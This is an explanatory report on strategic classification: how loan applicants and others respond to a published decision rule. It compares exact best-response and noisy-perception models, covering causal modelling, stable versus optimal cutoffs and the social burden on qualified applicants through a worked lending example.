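# How people respond to a classifier: cost-based and perceptual models, and whether strategic classification is causal modelling

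## Background: classifiers, responding agents and causal models

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects can change their features in response. In the usual example, a bank trains a classifier on the records of past borrowers. The classifier is a function that sorts loan applicants into those the bank accepts and those it rejects. Applicants then learn what improves their chances of acceptance, and some change the figures the classifier takes as input, so the patterns in the old records may stop holding. The same problem arises in hiring, university admissions and exams with pass marks. Moritz Hardt and colleagues posed the problem in this form in 2016, and *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys the work since then.

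The institution chooses and deploys the rule, and an agent is a person subject to it. Features are the recorded facts that the rule uses, such as income or the number of credit cards. The outcome is what the institution wants to predict, such as whether a borrower repays. Researchers call a response gaming if it changes only the decision, and improvement if it raises the true outcome. In Podimata's credit examples, opening another card account may raise an applicant's score without making them a safer borrower, whereas paying off debt does make them more creditworthy.

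### The lending example and the order of moves

In a simple example, a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100 and accepts everyone who scores at least the cutoff, θ = 60. Acceptance brings an applicant a reward of r = 1, and raising the score costs 0.1 a point. An applicant's score is x before responding to the rule and x′ afterwards. The rule f gives 1 (accept) if x′ ≥ θ and 0 otherwise. The cost function c gives an agent's cost of moving from one set of features to another; here c(x, x′) = 0.1(x′ − x) for any increase. An applicant at 55 can reach the cutoff at a cost of 0.5, half the reward, while an applicant at 45 would face a cost of 1.5, more than the reward. Real lenders use many features, and θ then stands for a list of weights.

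The lender first commits to a rule and publishes it, without knowing who will apply. Applicants see the rule and their own scores, and respond. The lender then applies the rule to the new scores, without having seen the old ones, and the borrowers it accepts repay or default. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, or leader-follower game. Because it moves first, the lender can take applicants' responses into account when choosing its cutoff, provided it can predict them.

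The sequence is a simplification. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the standard formalism assumes a population that has finished adapting, and does not specify how long adapting takes. Drivers rerouted by a navigation system may settle into new routes within hours. Loan applicants learn gradually how to respond to a new rule, and the lender may wait years to find out which of them default.

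### Two separate modelling questions

To predict what a cutoff will do, the lender needs a model of how features respond to the rule and a model of how outcomes respond to features. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) calls the first the agent model and the second the causal model.

Either can vary while the other stays fixed. Suppose there is one applicant at every whole score, and that before the lender publishes anything, exactly those at 60 or above would repay. Suppose also that every applicant up to ten points short raises their score to exactly the cutoff of 60, as exact optimisation predicts at these costs (counting the applicant at 50, for whom cost and reward are equal). If raising a score does not affect repayment, the lender makes ten bad loans, to the applicants who started between 50 and 59. If raising a score does lead to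 repayment, because the only way to raise it is to pay down debt, all ten repay and the lender makes no mistakes. The lender sees the same scores in both cases.

Early work in the field assumed that agents' outcomes stayed the same when they changed their features, so it counted every response as gaming. Later work lets some features affect the outcome when agents change them.

A rule can also affect the outcome without changing the applicant's features. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges higher interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. The lender in this report's example offers everyone the same terms, so its rule can't affect default in this way.

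### What agents optimise against

Most answers to the feature question have agents weigh a reward against a cost. In the cost-based model, which some papers call standard microfoundations, an agent knows the rule exactly and picks the x′ that maximises

r · f(x′) − c(x, x′).

That choice is the agent's best response. In a perceptual model, agents respond to the rule as they perceive it, which may differ from the deployed rule.

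Perceptual models usually keep the cost function, though the label "perceptual versus cost-based" can suggest otherwise. They differ from cost-based models in what agents optimise against: a perceived rule instead of the true one. In the noisy response model from *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021), each agent adds a random error to the rule's parameters and then maximises reward minus cost as before. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024), agents misjudge how much weight each feature carries, but the reward and cost are unchanged. Agents who optimise correctly against a misperceived rule can still be rejected or spend more than they need to. If the true cutoff is 60, an applicant at 52 who believes it is 57 spends 0.5 and is rejected, while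 an applicant at 56 who believes it is 65 spends 0.9 when 0.4 would have been enough.

A few models don't use a cost function. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe one, by Mofakhami and colleagues, in which rejected applicants replace some of their feature values with those of other people chosen at random, and nobody maximises anything.

### Structural causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

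The field borrows the language of structural causal models for the outcome question. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which describes how the variable is produced from its direct causes and noise. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, compares such a model to a computer program that generates a population step by step from random seeds. The program holds more information than the data it generates, because one can edit a line and run it again.

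Editing a line is an intervention. The notation do(X := x) means replacing the equation that normally produces X with the value x and leaving every other equation unchanged. This differs from looking up the people who happen to have X = x. In one of the textbook's toy populations, lack of exercise causes both excess weight and heart disease, and weight has no effect on the heart. A third of overweight people in that population have heart disease, compared with a sixth of everyone. If an intervention makes the whole population overweight, the rate stays at a sixth. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) defines X as a cause of Y if intervening to set X to different values gives different distributions of Y.

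An example with two variables shows why a lender should care. Let X be an applicant's credit score and Y their financial reliability, both standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8. At least two causal models fit this description. U_X and U_Y are independent standard normal noise terms.

| | The score causes reliability | Reliability causes the score |
|---|---|---|
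| Equations | X := U_X; Y := 0.8X + 0.6U_Y | Y := U_Y; X := 0.8Y + 0.6U_X |
| Correlation of X and Y | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average change in Y when an intervention raises X by 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The factor 0.6 keeps the variances at 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The two worlds have the same joint distribution, not only the same correlation, so any table of past applicants is equally likely in both. A classifier trained on such a table would predict equally well in both until applicants began to respond. If the score causes reliability, an applicant who raises X by 1 becomes 0.8 more reliable on average, but if reliability causes the score, raising X does not change reliability.

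Describing the effect on a particular applicant requires a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened to that person if X had been different. The textbook gives a three-step method for working this out. For example, the method can be used to find what Y would have been at X = 0.5 for an applicant who has X = −0.5 and Y = 0.2.

1. Infer the noise from what happened. Where the score causes reliability, U_Y = (0.2 − 0.8 × (−0.5)) / 0.6 = 1, so this applicant is more reliable than the score suggests.
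2. Intervene, setting X := 0.5.
3. Recompute with the inferred noise: Y = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0.

Reliability would have risen from 0.2 to 1.0. Setting X to 0.5 for the whole population would give an average Y of only 0.4, because the average person lacks this applicant's favourable noise. If reliability causes the score, the recipe leaves Y at 0.2.

Strategic classification needs counterfactuals because agents decide how to respond based on the features they already have. Miller and colleagues therefore treat each response as an intervention on that agent's features, made after conditioning on the original ones. For a lender who sees only scores, applicants at X = −0.5 have an average reliability of −0.4 in both worlds. If they all move to 0.5, the lender would use the old records to predict an average of 0.4. That prediction is correct if the score causes reliability, but it is 0.8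 too high if reliability causes the score, because the applicants' average reliability then stays at −0.4.

The lender cannot find out which situation it is in by collecting more data of the same kind. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, gives an example with a chain of three variables. If the noise is normally distributed, the same data are compatible with either a sizeable effect of the first variable on the last or no effect. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) makes the general point that, with only two variables, the direction of causation cannot be determined without interventions or additional assumptions. There may also be a hidden common cause, such as steady employment, that raises both score and reliability, so that the two move together even though changing the score would not affect reliability.

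Further assumptions can help determine which variable is the cause. Ni shows that cause and effect can be distinguished in linear equations if the noise is non-normal, or if it is normal and has the same variance in every equation. The equal-variance assumption depends on the units of measurement, so standardising the variables, as in the table above, can violate it. Such assumptions may not hold in real data. When Mooij and colleagues tried several methods on 100 real pairs of variables whose causal direction they had judged from background knowledge, one of the best got 63 per cent right, plus or minus 10, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A lender could instead run an experiment by changing some applicants' scores, or its own rule, and observing who repays.

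### Distribution maps, stable rules and optimal rules

Perdomo and colleagues combine the agent model and the causal model in a single object, the distribution map D. It takes a rule θ and returns D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes after the institution has deployed θ and people have responded. They write that, in causal terms, D(θ) is the result of an intervention that sets the rule to θ. Because the map covers changes in both the features and the outcomes that go with given features, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction, the study of predictions that alter what they predict.

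A rule is performatively stable if it is optimal on the data it produces, so retraining gives the institution no reason to change it. A rule is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error of all rules when each is measured on the data it would produce. The institution can check stability using only data from the rule it has deployed, but to find the optimum it has to know or guess how people would respond to rules it has never tried.

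The lending example shows that a stable cutoff need not be optimal. Suppose there is one applicant at each score, everyone within ten points of the cutoff climbs to it, and climbing does not affect repayment. At a cutoff of 60, eleven applicants end up at exactly 60, and ten of them default. A lender who retrains on those data moves the cutoff to 61 to reject the whole group. Applicants who started between 51 and 60 then climb to 61, where nine of the eleven default, and the lender moves the cutoff again. Retraining stops at 65, where six of the eleven applicants at the cutoff repay and five default, because rejecting them all would cost the lender more than it saved. The cutoff of 65 is therefore stable, but 70 is optimal. At 70, only applicants who started at 60 or above can reach the cutoff, and all of them repay, so the lender makes no errors. Retraining never reaches 70 because it stops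 at 65. If climbing did produce repayment, the original cutoff of 60 would already be both stable and free of errors.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges, and ends close to the optimum, if small changes in the rule cause only small changes in the data and if the measure of error is sufficiently smooth and strongly convex. A count of a lender's wrong decisions does not meet the second condition.

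"Optimal" here also means best for the lender. At a cutoff of 70, the applicant who started at 60 has to spend the full value of the loan to get it, even though they would have repaid it anyway.

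## The cost-based model: exact best response to a known rule

A cutoff of 70 is the lender's best choice in the example above only because every applicant knows the rule and responds to it exactly. Podimata found the same assumption in the vast majority of research on strategic classification, and *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) still treats exact best response as the typical model. The standard version comes from *Strategic Classification*, a 2015 preprint by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues that appeared at a conference in 2016.

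### The game and the best response

Hardt and colleagues call the institution Jury and the agents Contestant. Jury knows the cost function, the distribution of people and a true classifier h, which gives each person's correct label. It publishes a rule f, and Contestant then chooses new features for each person. Labels are +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and an agent with features x moves to the x′ that maximises

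f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Acceptance raises the first term from −1 to +1, so an agent will change its features to gain acceptance if the cost is below 2. The lending example uses labels of 1 and 0 and a reward of r = 1, which makes the limit 1. An agent that the rule already accepts does not move. Any other agent finds the lowest-cost set of features that the rule accepts, and moves there if the cost is below the limit. When cost and reward are exactly equal, Hardt and colleagues assume that the agent does not move, whereas the applicants in the lending example do.

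With a single score and a cost that depends only on the distance climbed, the response has the simple form used in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026). At 0.1 a point and a reward of 1, an applicant can afford to climb ten points, so

x′ = θ if θ − 10 ≤ x < θ, and x′ = x otherwise.

Jury's payoff is the probability that its decision matches h for the person's original features, so every response counts as gaming. Hardt and colleagues begin with the example of the number of books in a family's home, which predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used that number for admissions, parents could fill an attic with books nobody reads.

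### The main result: separable costs

The model is easiest to solve when the cost function is separable, meaning that it has the form

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}.

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which assigns every state a number. Moving to a state with a higher number costs the difference, and moving to one with a lower number is free. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. In the lending example, the function is 0.1 times the score.

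Separable costs simplify Jury's problem because any agent who wants acceptance will move to the accepted state with the lowest value of c₂. Call that value s. With labels of +1 and −1, the agents accepted after responding are those with c₁(x) > s − 2, however complicated the rule is otherwise. Jury therefore loses nothing by using a simpler rule that accepts every state where c₂ is at least s, and it only has to choose s. The algorithm in *Strategic Classification* tries each relevant value of s on a set of labelled examples, counts how many people would get the wrong decision after responding, and keeps the value with the fewest errors. In the lending example, the applicants who should get loans start at 60 or above and can climb ten points, so the algorithm would choose a cutoff of 70.

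Hardt and colleagues prove that, given enough examples, this procedure gets arbitrarily close to the best accuracy any rule could achieve against responding agents, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. It also runs efficiently even when h belongs to a class of classifiers that is computationally hard to learn in the ordinary way. Their intuition is that agents' movements smooth out the details that make such classifiers hard to learn.

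The result depends heavily on the cost function. With a linear cost, where changing each feature has a fixed cost per unit, those unit costs alone determine the relative weights of the features in the final rule, and the data determine only the cutoff. A feature that costs nothing to change gets no weight, even if it predicted the outcome very well before anyone responded to the rule.

For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even closely approximating the best achievable accuracy is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. This holds even if the cost is an ordinary distance and Jury knows everyone's correct label. They extend their algorithm to costs that are the minimum of several separable functions, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of functions.

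Hardt and colleagues also tested the method on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They set the costs of changing 15 features by hand, using only the values 1, −1 and 0.1, which they described as rather arbitrary. To allow for errors in these costs, they gave the simulated spammers a different cost function from the one used in the algorithm. The method still beat a support vector machine, a standard classifier that doesn't account for strategic responses, even when the spammers changed their features only a little. The experiment shows that the method tolerates some error in the costs, but not whether real spammers best-respond, because the responses were calculated rather than observed.

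### The empty band and the spike

Exact best response produces a distinctive pattern in the data. Suppose again that there is one applicant at each whole score from 0 to 100, and that the true standard is fixed at 60. Only applicants who start at 60 or above repay, and raising a score does not change whether the applicant repays.

| Score | Applicants before responding | After responding to a cutoff of 60 | After responding to a cutoff of 70 |
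|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50–59 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 60 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 61–69 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 70 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 71–100 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Each cutoff produces an empty band just below it and a spike exactly on it. With a cutoff of 60, an applicant who stopped at 58 would have wasted their effort, and one who went on to 62 would have worked for two points they didn't need.

The cutoff of 70 prevents the lender's bad loans, but the ten qualified applicants who score between 60 and 69 now have to raise their scores to 70 to get loans they would have repaid anyway.

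### Social burden

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, proposed a measure of what such applicants have to pay. An agent's individual burden is the least they could spend to get a positive decision. The social burden is the average of this amount over qualified agents, those whose true outcome y is 1:

Burden(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1 | y = 1 ].

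At a cutoff of 70, the individual burden is 1 for the applicant at 60, 0.6 for the one at 64 and 0.2 for the one at 68. Applicants who start at 70 or above have no burden. The total for all 41 qualified applicants is 5.5, which gives a social burden of about 0.13.

| Cutoff | Bad loans | Qualified applicants without a loan | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 5 | 0 | 0.04 |
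| 70 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 75 | 0 | 5 | 0.29 |

The measure includes costs that agents would choose not to pay. At a cutoff of 75, the applicant at 60 would need to spend 1.5 to get a loan worth 1, so they stay at 60. The measure still counts their burden as 1.5.

Between 60 and 70, the lender can reduce its errors only by increasing the burden on qualified applicants. Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general, provided that larger increases in the likelihood of a good outcome cost more. As an institution raises its threshold, its accuracy rises and then falls, while the social burden never falls. Any rule more accurate than the one that ignores responses therefore imposes a higher burden.

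Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should often choose a threshold below the most accurate one. For example, an aid organisation deciding who needs help after a disaster can't waste much aid on people who game its rule, but raising the threshold hurts people in need who may find it very costly to change their features. They also show that the Nash equilibria, in which neither side gains by changing its choice, are a range of thresholds, the highest of which is the most accurate. In the lending example, the equilibria are the cutoffs from 65 to 70. A lender that settled at 65 would make five bad loans but cut the burden by almost three-quarters.

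The burden may also differ between groups. Suppose a second group of applicants has the same scores, but raising a score costs them 0.2 a point. At a cutoff of 70, the group's social burden is 0.27, twice that of the first group. Raising a score by more than five points is not worth the cost to its members, so those scoring between 60 and 64 don't get loans although they would repay. Milli and colleagues prove that the gap between two such groups widens as the cutoff rises. The gap can also widen if costs are equal but qualified members of one group start with lower scores, as Milli and colleagues found for black borrowers in a sample of 301,536 US credit scores.

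### What the cost function has to carry

For a given rule and reward, the cost function determines who changes their features, which ones they change and by how much. It has to represent money, time, effort and less obvious obstacles. Milli and colleagues suggest that low-income students, who often have less information about colleges, effectively face higher costs in adapting their applications. In the Apontador experiment, most features were technically easy to change, and the costs mainly represented lost revenue. For example, a spammer can easily delete a link from an advertisement, but the advertisement may then be useless.

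Researchers usually choose a cost function for its convenient form. Podimata identifies two main families, separable costs and costs proportional to the distance between the old and new features. According to *The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020), straight-line distance suits actions that change several features at once, while a weighted sum of the separate changes suits cases where each feature has its own action. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) uses a matrix to set the relative cost of changing each feature, and lets a firm's earlier decisions affect later costs. Many models require that keeping the same features costs nothing, and that moving directly to a new set of features costs no more than moving through an intermediate set.

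The wrong cost function can lead to a bad rule. If climbing costs 0.05 a point instead of 0.1, applicants can climb 20 points, and the lender makes ten bad loans at a cutoff of 70. If it costs 0.2, the lender turns away five applicants who would have repaid. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023), show that even a slight error can matter a great deal when there are several features. They prove that robustness can't be guaranteed without assumptions about the data and about how far the guessed costs are from the true ones. They propose choosing the rule with the best worst-case performance over a family of possible costs.

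Ignoring costs altogether can be worse. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), Levanon and Rosenfeld repeated the Apontador experiment with a modified cost function, because a purely linear one lets agents move in some directions at no cost. One classifier's accuracy fell from 81 per cent before anyone responded to about 54 per cent afterwards, when random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Training with the correct response model brought accuracy back to about 80 per cent in a range of settings. The responses were again simulated, so the recovery shows how valuable it is to know the right model but is little evidence of how easily an institution could find it.

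Costs can also be estimated from evidence. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), estimated them in a field experiment and used the estimates to build a decision rule. Ahmadi and colleagues give an algorithm that starts with no information about the costs and revises its estimates as it makes mistakes.

### Why nobody who moves stops short

Two common modifications make the model less rigid by letting agents have different costs or optimise only approximately. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that under either one, an agent who moves still never ends up below the cutoff.

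When costs differ between agents, each agent still either stays put, for a payoff of zero, or moves exactly to the cutoff, and their cost determines only which they do. An applicant at 55 climbs to 60 if their cost is 0.1 a point and stays at 55 if it is 0.3. If costs range from 0.1 to 0.5 a point, everyone within two points of the cutoff still climbs, so the band from 58 to 60 stays empty. The band can fill all the way to the cutoff only if costs have no upper limit, so that even a tiny change costs some people just below the cutoff more than they would gain. Even then, nobody in the band has moved there from a lower score.

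Under Miller and colleagues' version of approximate optimising, an agent must get at least a fixed fraction of the highest payoff available. An applicant at 55 who faces a cutoff of 60 can get at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the fraction is 0.8, the applicant must get at least 0.4, so they can move to any score from 60 to 61. They cannot stay at 55, where the payoff is zero, or stop at 58, where it is −0.3. No fraction would permit a negative payoff, because the agent can always get zero by doing nothing. This kind of approximation therefore spreads the spike out above the cutoff but leaves the band below it empty.

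To explain why some agents make the effort to move and still fail, a model has to drop either the assumption that they know where the cutoff is or the assumption that they can control exactly where they end up.

### Objection: the response is discontinuous

Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that exact best response is a poor foundation for studying classification. Their first proposition makes the spike and the empty band into a general test for exact best response. If features had a continuous distribution before the rule and have a different but still continuous one afterwards, no valid cost function can explain the change as exact best response. A cost function is valid here if it is continuous, is zero for staying put and rises as an agent moves further along a straight line.

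The proof is that an agent who moves to a point strictly inside the accepted region could have stopped at a nearer point on the boundary, which the rule also accepts and which costs less to reach. So everyone who moves stops exactly on the boundary. If more than a negligible share of people move, a lump of probability forms there, which a continuous distribution cannot contain.

Applicants who raise their scores stop at the cutoff because the reward is all-or-nothing. If every extra point earned a slightly lower interest rate, they would have reasons to stop at many different scores. With a yes-or-no decision, a score of 59 is worth no more than a score of 20 if both are below the cutoff.

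This objection depends on evidence that real distributions are smooth. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite credit scores and restaurant ratings without visible jumps at their cutoffs. But a smooth distribution counts against the model only if people were responding to the cutoff, since the distribution would also look smooth if they ignored it.

### Objection: retraining never settles if some people ignore the rule

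The two remaining objections concern a setting where each agent has a single score and the institution accepts everyone above a threshold. Scores have a continuous distribution. The probability of a good outcome rises strictly with the original score and equals one half at some score within the range of possible thresholds. That score is the best threshold when nobody responds to the rule. Responding does not change anyone's outcome.

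A stable threshold exists if all agents best-respond or if none respond. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no stable threshold exists when some agents best-respond and the rest never respond, provided that those who never respond are a random sample of the population. Even a locally stable threshold, which only has to withstand small adjustments, does not exist in this case.

The lending example shows why. Suppose a tenth of applicants never respond and the cutoff is 64. Everyone else has left the band just below 64, so only those who never respond remain there, and those between 60 and 64 would repay. Lowering the cutoff slightly would admit some of them and no one else, so 64 cannot be stable. The same argument applies to any cutoff above 60. At 60 or below, the spike at the cutoff consists almost entirely of people who will default, so the lender does better by moving the cutoff just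 above the spike.

A lender who keeps retraining therefore goes round in a loop. The cutoff climbs past each new spike as before, but instead of settling at 65 it drops back to 60, to let in the good borrowers who never respond. Applying the formula of Jagadeesan and colleagues to evenly spread scores and a sharp standard at 60, the drop comes at

(130 − 70p) / (2 − p),

where p is the fraction who never respond. For p = 0.1 this is about 64.7, and for p = 0.01 it is just under 65. One person in a hundred who ignores the rule is therefore enough to keep the cutoff moving between 60 and almost 65 forever. Jagadeesan and colleagues saw similar swings in a simulation with 100,000 individuals.

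When every agent responds exactly, a learning algorithm can also cycle between rules forever. Ahmadi and colleagues give an example using the perceptron, which adjusts a linear classifier after each mistake. Under one rule, an unqualified agent can copy the features of a qualified one, and the algorithm accepts both. It corrects this mistake by changing the rule, but the qualified agent cannot get accepted under the new one. Correcting that second mistake restores the original rule, and the cycle repeats, even though another linear rule would classify everyone in the example correctly. Ahmadi and colleagues avoid the problem by having the algorithm learn from data points adjusted to allow for possible manipulation.

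These results make the model unreliable for predicting what happens under retraining, but less so for choosing the best cutoff. In the lending example, 70 remains the cutoff with the fewest errors as long as fewer than half of applicants ignore the rule. If a tenth ignore it, a lender who stays at 70 loses about one good borrower on average and makes no bad loans.

### Objection: the highest threshold and the heaviest burden

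The last objection concerns a lender who uses the model to choose a cutoff in advance. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare exact best response with a broad class of other response models in the same one-dimensional setting. Agents in this class don't have to know the rule or maximise anything, but they never spend more than a positive decision is worth to them, and lowering the threshold never turns an acceptance into a rejection. People who never respond meet both conditions, and so do agents in the noisy response model, who best-respond to a slightly wrong version of the rule. People's responses may depend on their features, but not on their true outcome as well.

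Within this class, no response model has a higher optimal threshold than exact best response. Suppose a lender sets the cutoff at 70. Nobody who started below 60 can reach it without spending more than the loan is worth, so a higher cutoff would prevent no bad loans and could only shut out people who are more likely than not to repay. This is true however applicants behave, provided they meet the two conditions, though the best cutoff may be lower depending on how they respond. Since the social burden rises with the threshold, planning for exact best response also gives the highest burden of any model in the class.

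If nobody responds, the best cutoff in the example is 60, where the lender makes no errors and the burden is zero. A lender who expected exact best response and chose 70 would turn away the ten good borrowers who score between 60 and 70. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) also finds that when some agents abstain from moving, a classifier trained on rational responses makes its extra mistakes close to the boundary.

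Jagadeesan and colleagues add a moral argument that if several response models are plausible, an institution should not pick the one that places the greatest burden on the people it judges. This is a good reason for caution when the evidence leaves the choice of model open, but it doesn't show that the best-response model is wrong. If applicants do best-respond, a lender that lowers its cutoff to spare them will make more bad loans, and it should count those loans as the cost of reducing the burden.

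### The case for keeping the model

Exact best response is often easy to compute. Suppose a rule accepts anyone with w · x ≥ θ, where w is a list of weights, and the cost is k times the straight-line distance moved. An agent below the threshold is at a distance of

d = (θ − w · x) / ‖w‖

from acceptance, and moves straight to the boundary if kd is no more than r. An institution can insert this formula into its training procedure and choose the weights that work best after everyone has moved. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) deals with the harder case of rules that are not linear, where no such formula is available and the institution needs a separate routine to calculate each response. Even with exact best response, finding the best rule overall is intractable in general, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also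 considers rules that are only locally optimal.

Alternative models usually need more information. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) lists agents who respond with noise, improve their position step by step or plan for future rewards. An institution using one of these models would have to find out what it costs people to change, and also how large their errors are, how fast they adjust or how much they care about the future.

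The model can also serve as a worst case. Podimata writes that assuming full knowledge of the rule is useful for this purpose, although far from the truth in practice. By the argument about the highest threshold, a cutoff of 70 guarantees the lender no bad loans as long as nobody spends more than the loan is worth, whether or not applicants know the rule. But qualified applicants who misjudge the cutoff or never respond may still miss out. Some theoretical results assume even less. Podimata describes work by Chen and colleagues that assumes only a limit on how far agents can move, and doesn't require them to best-respond.

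The assumptions may be close to true in some settings. Jagadeesan and colleagues accept that jumps can appear when people know the rule and fully control the score, as teachers did when they marked their own students' exams. Keeping the rule secret does not reliably prevent this. Hardt and colleagues note that information about a classifier can leak, outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions, and regulations sometimes require transparency.

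Knowledge of a rule may take time to spread. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. They suggest that an institution could plan for exact best response but raise its threshold gradually. The lender would set its threshold at 60 and raise it toward 70 only as applicants learned how to respond.

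## The noisy response model: each agent perceives a shifted rule

Raising a threshold only as applicants learn how to respond makes sense if some of them know the rule better than others. The noisy response model of Jagadeesan and colleagues builds this uneven knowledge into each agent's decision. An agent with features x perceives the rule's parameters as θ + η instead of θ, and moves to the x′ that maximises

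r · f(x′; θ + η) − c(x, x′), with η ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here f(x′; θ + η) is the decision the agent expects at x′. Each agent has their own error η, drawn independently for each parameter from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The reward and the cost are the same as in the cost-based model, and the institution still judges everyone by the true θ.

Each agent's error stays the same when the rule changes. An applicant with η = −3 aims for 57 when the cutoff is 60 and for 67 when it is 70. This applicant gets a loan only if their original score already meets the cutoff, because any increase they make leaves them three points short.

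The idea comes from smoothed analysis, which adds small random perturbations to an algorithm's inputs to explain why some algorithms with poor worst-case performance run well in practice. Jagadeesan and colleagues intend η to cover several possible sources of error. People may find a rule hard to interpret, have little access to it or lack full control over their own features.

### An applicant with a four-point error

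Suppose σ is 4 points in the lending example, the true cutoff is 60, and an applicant starts at 55. They are willing to raise their score by up to ten points, so they will move to any cutoff they perceive between 55 and 65. Those limits are each 1.25 standard deviations from the true cutoff.

| Error η | Perceived cutoff | What the applicant does | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 or less | 55 or less | Stays, believing they already pass | 11% |
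| −5 to 0 | 55 to 60 | Moves and falls short | 39% |
| 0 to 5 | 60 to 65 | Moves and passes | 39% |
| More than 5 | Above 65 | Stays, believing a loan is out of reach | 11% |

Under exact best response, every applicant at 55 would move to 60 and get a loan. Under noisy response, 79 per cent of them move, and half of those who move do not get a loan.

Misperception also leads some people to act when they have no reason to. An applicant who scores 62 already qualifies for the loan, but has about a 31 per cent chance of perceiving a cutoff between 62 and 72 and raising their score to meet it, which gains them nothing.

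Each agent treats the perceived cutoff as certain and stops exactly there, without allowing for their own error. An applicant at 55 gains nothing on average by responding, spending an average of 0.39 for a 39 per cent chance of a loan worth 1. An applicant at 52 does worse, spending an average of 0.42 for a 19 per cent chance.

This matters even when the errors are tiny. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that the distribution of features approaches the one under exact best response as σ shrinks towards zero. The decisions, however, do not approach those under exact best response. With σ at a hundredth of a point, almost half of those who move still stop just below the cutoff, so at a cutoff of 60 the lender makes 4.5 bad loans on average, compared with ten under exact best response. Real applicants who knew that they might be slightly wrong would move a little further. If σ were a tenth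 of a point, an extra 0.3 points would cost only 0.03 and would raise the chance of success from 50 to 99.9 per cent.

### Why the error goes on the rule and not on the response

A simpler way to get smooth data would be to let agents best-respond exactly and then add random noise to the features they end up with. Jagadeesan and colleagues reject this because it breaks what they call the expenditure constraint, that no agent spends more on changing their features than a positive decision is worth:

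c(x, x′) ≤ r.

An applicant at 51 would pay 0.9 to climb to 60. If noise then added three points, they would end up at 63, having paid 1.2 for a loan worth 1. When the error is in the perceived rule, the applicant compares cost with reward before moving, so they never pay more than the loan is worth, however wrong they are about the cutoff.

The constraint also reduces how much an institution has to learn. If the lender is choosing between cutoffs from 60 to 70, only applicants who start between 50 and 80 could change the lender's decision by moving, so the lender can ignore everyone else's behaviour. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that, with a single score and a distribution map that changes gradually, the number of responses the institution needs to observe is proportional to the square of the share of people in that range. If 30 per cent of applicants are in it, the lender needs about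 9 per cent as many observations as it would if all applicants were in it.

But the argument against noisy responses assumes that an agent's cost depends on the features they end up with. Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, model a student who knows a college's admission rule and chooses how hard to study, but can't fully control their exam score. The student's cost depends on the score they aim at, and luck then raises or lowers the actual score without changing that cost. A student can therefore get a lucky score without exceeding the expenditure constraint, so the constraint gives no reason to prefer misperception to imperfect control.

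### Smooth data and stable cutoffs

The error in the perceived rule removes both the spike at the cutoff and the empty band below it. Applicants aim at different scores, covering the whole range near the cutoff, and some who start in the band stay there because they misjudge the cutoff.

Jagadeesan and colleagues call the general property aggregate smoothness. Suppose an institution deploys θ, collects the resulting data, and measures how often another rule θ′ would be wrong on those data. A response model is aggregately smooth if the slope of this error rate with respect to θ′ always exists and changes continuously with both θ and θ′. With a single score and a threshold rule, a model is aggregately smooth if the densities of scores among good and bad borrowers have no jumps and change continuously as the threshold moves. Noisy response meets this condition for any σ above zero if the original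 scores have a continuous distribution.

Any aggregately smooth model has at least one locally stable rule. The proof considers an institution that adjusts its rule by a small step according to the slope of the error rate on its current data. Under aggregate smoothness, this step is a continuous function from the set of possible rules to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one rule unchanged. This guarantee is weaker than the stability of the cutoffs in the lending example, because a locally stable rule may only be a point where the slope is zero, and a better rule may exist further away. The result also doesn't guarantee that retraining will find a locally stable rule.

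If a random fraction of agents never respond to the rule, and the error rate on the original population is smooth, the mixture is still aggregately smooth and has a locally stable rule.

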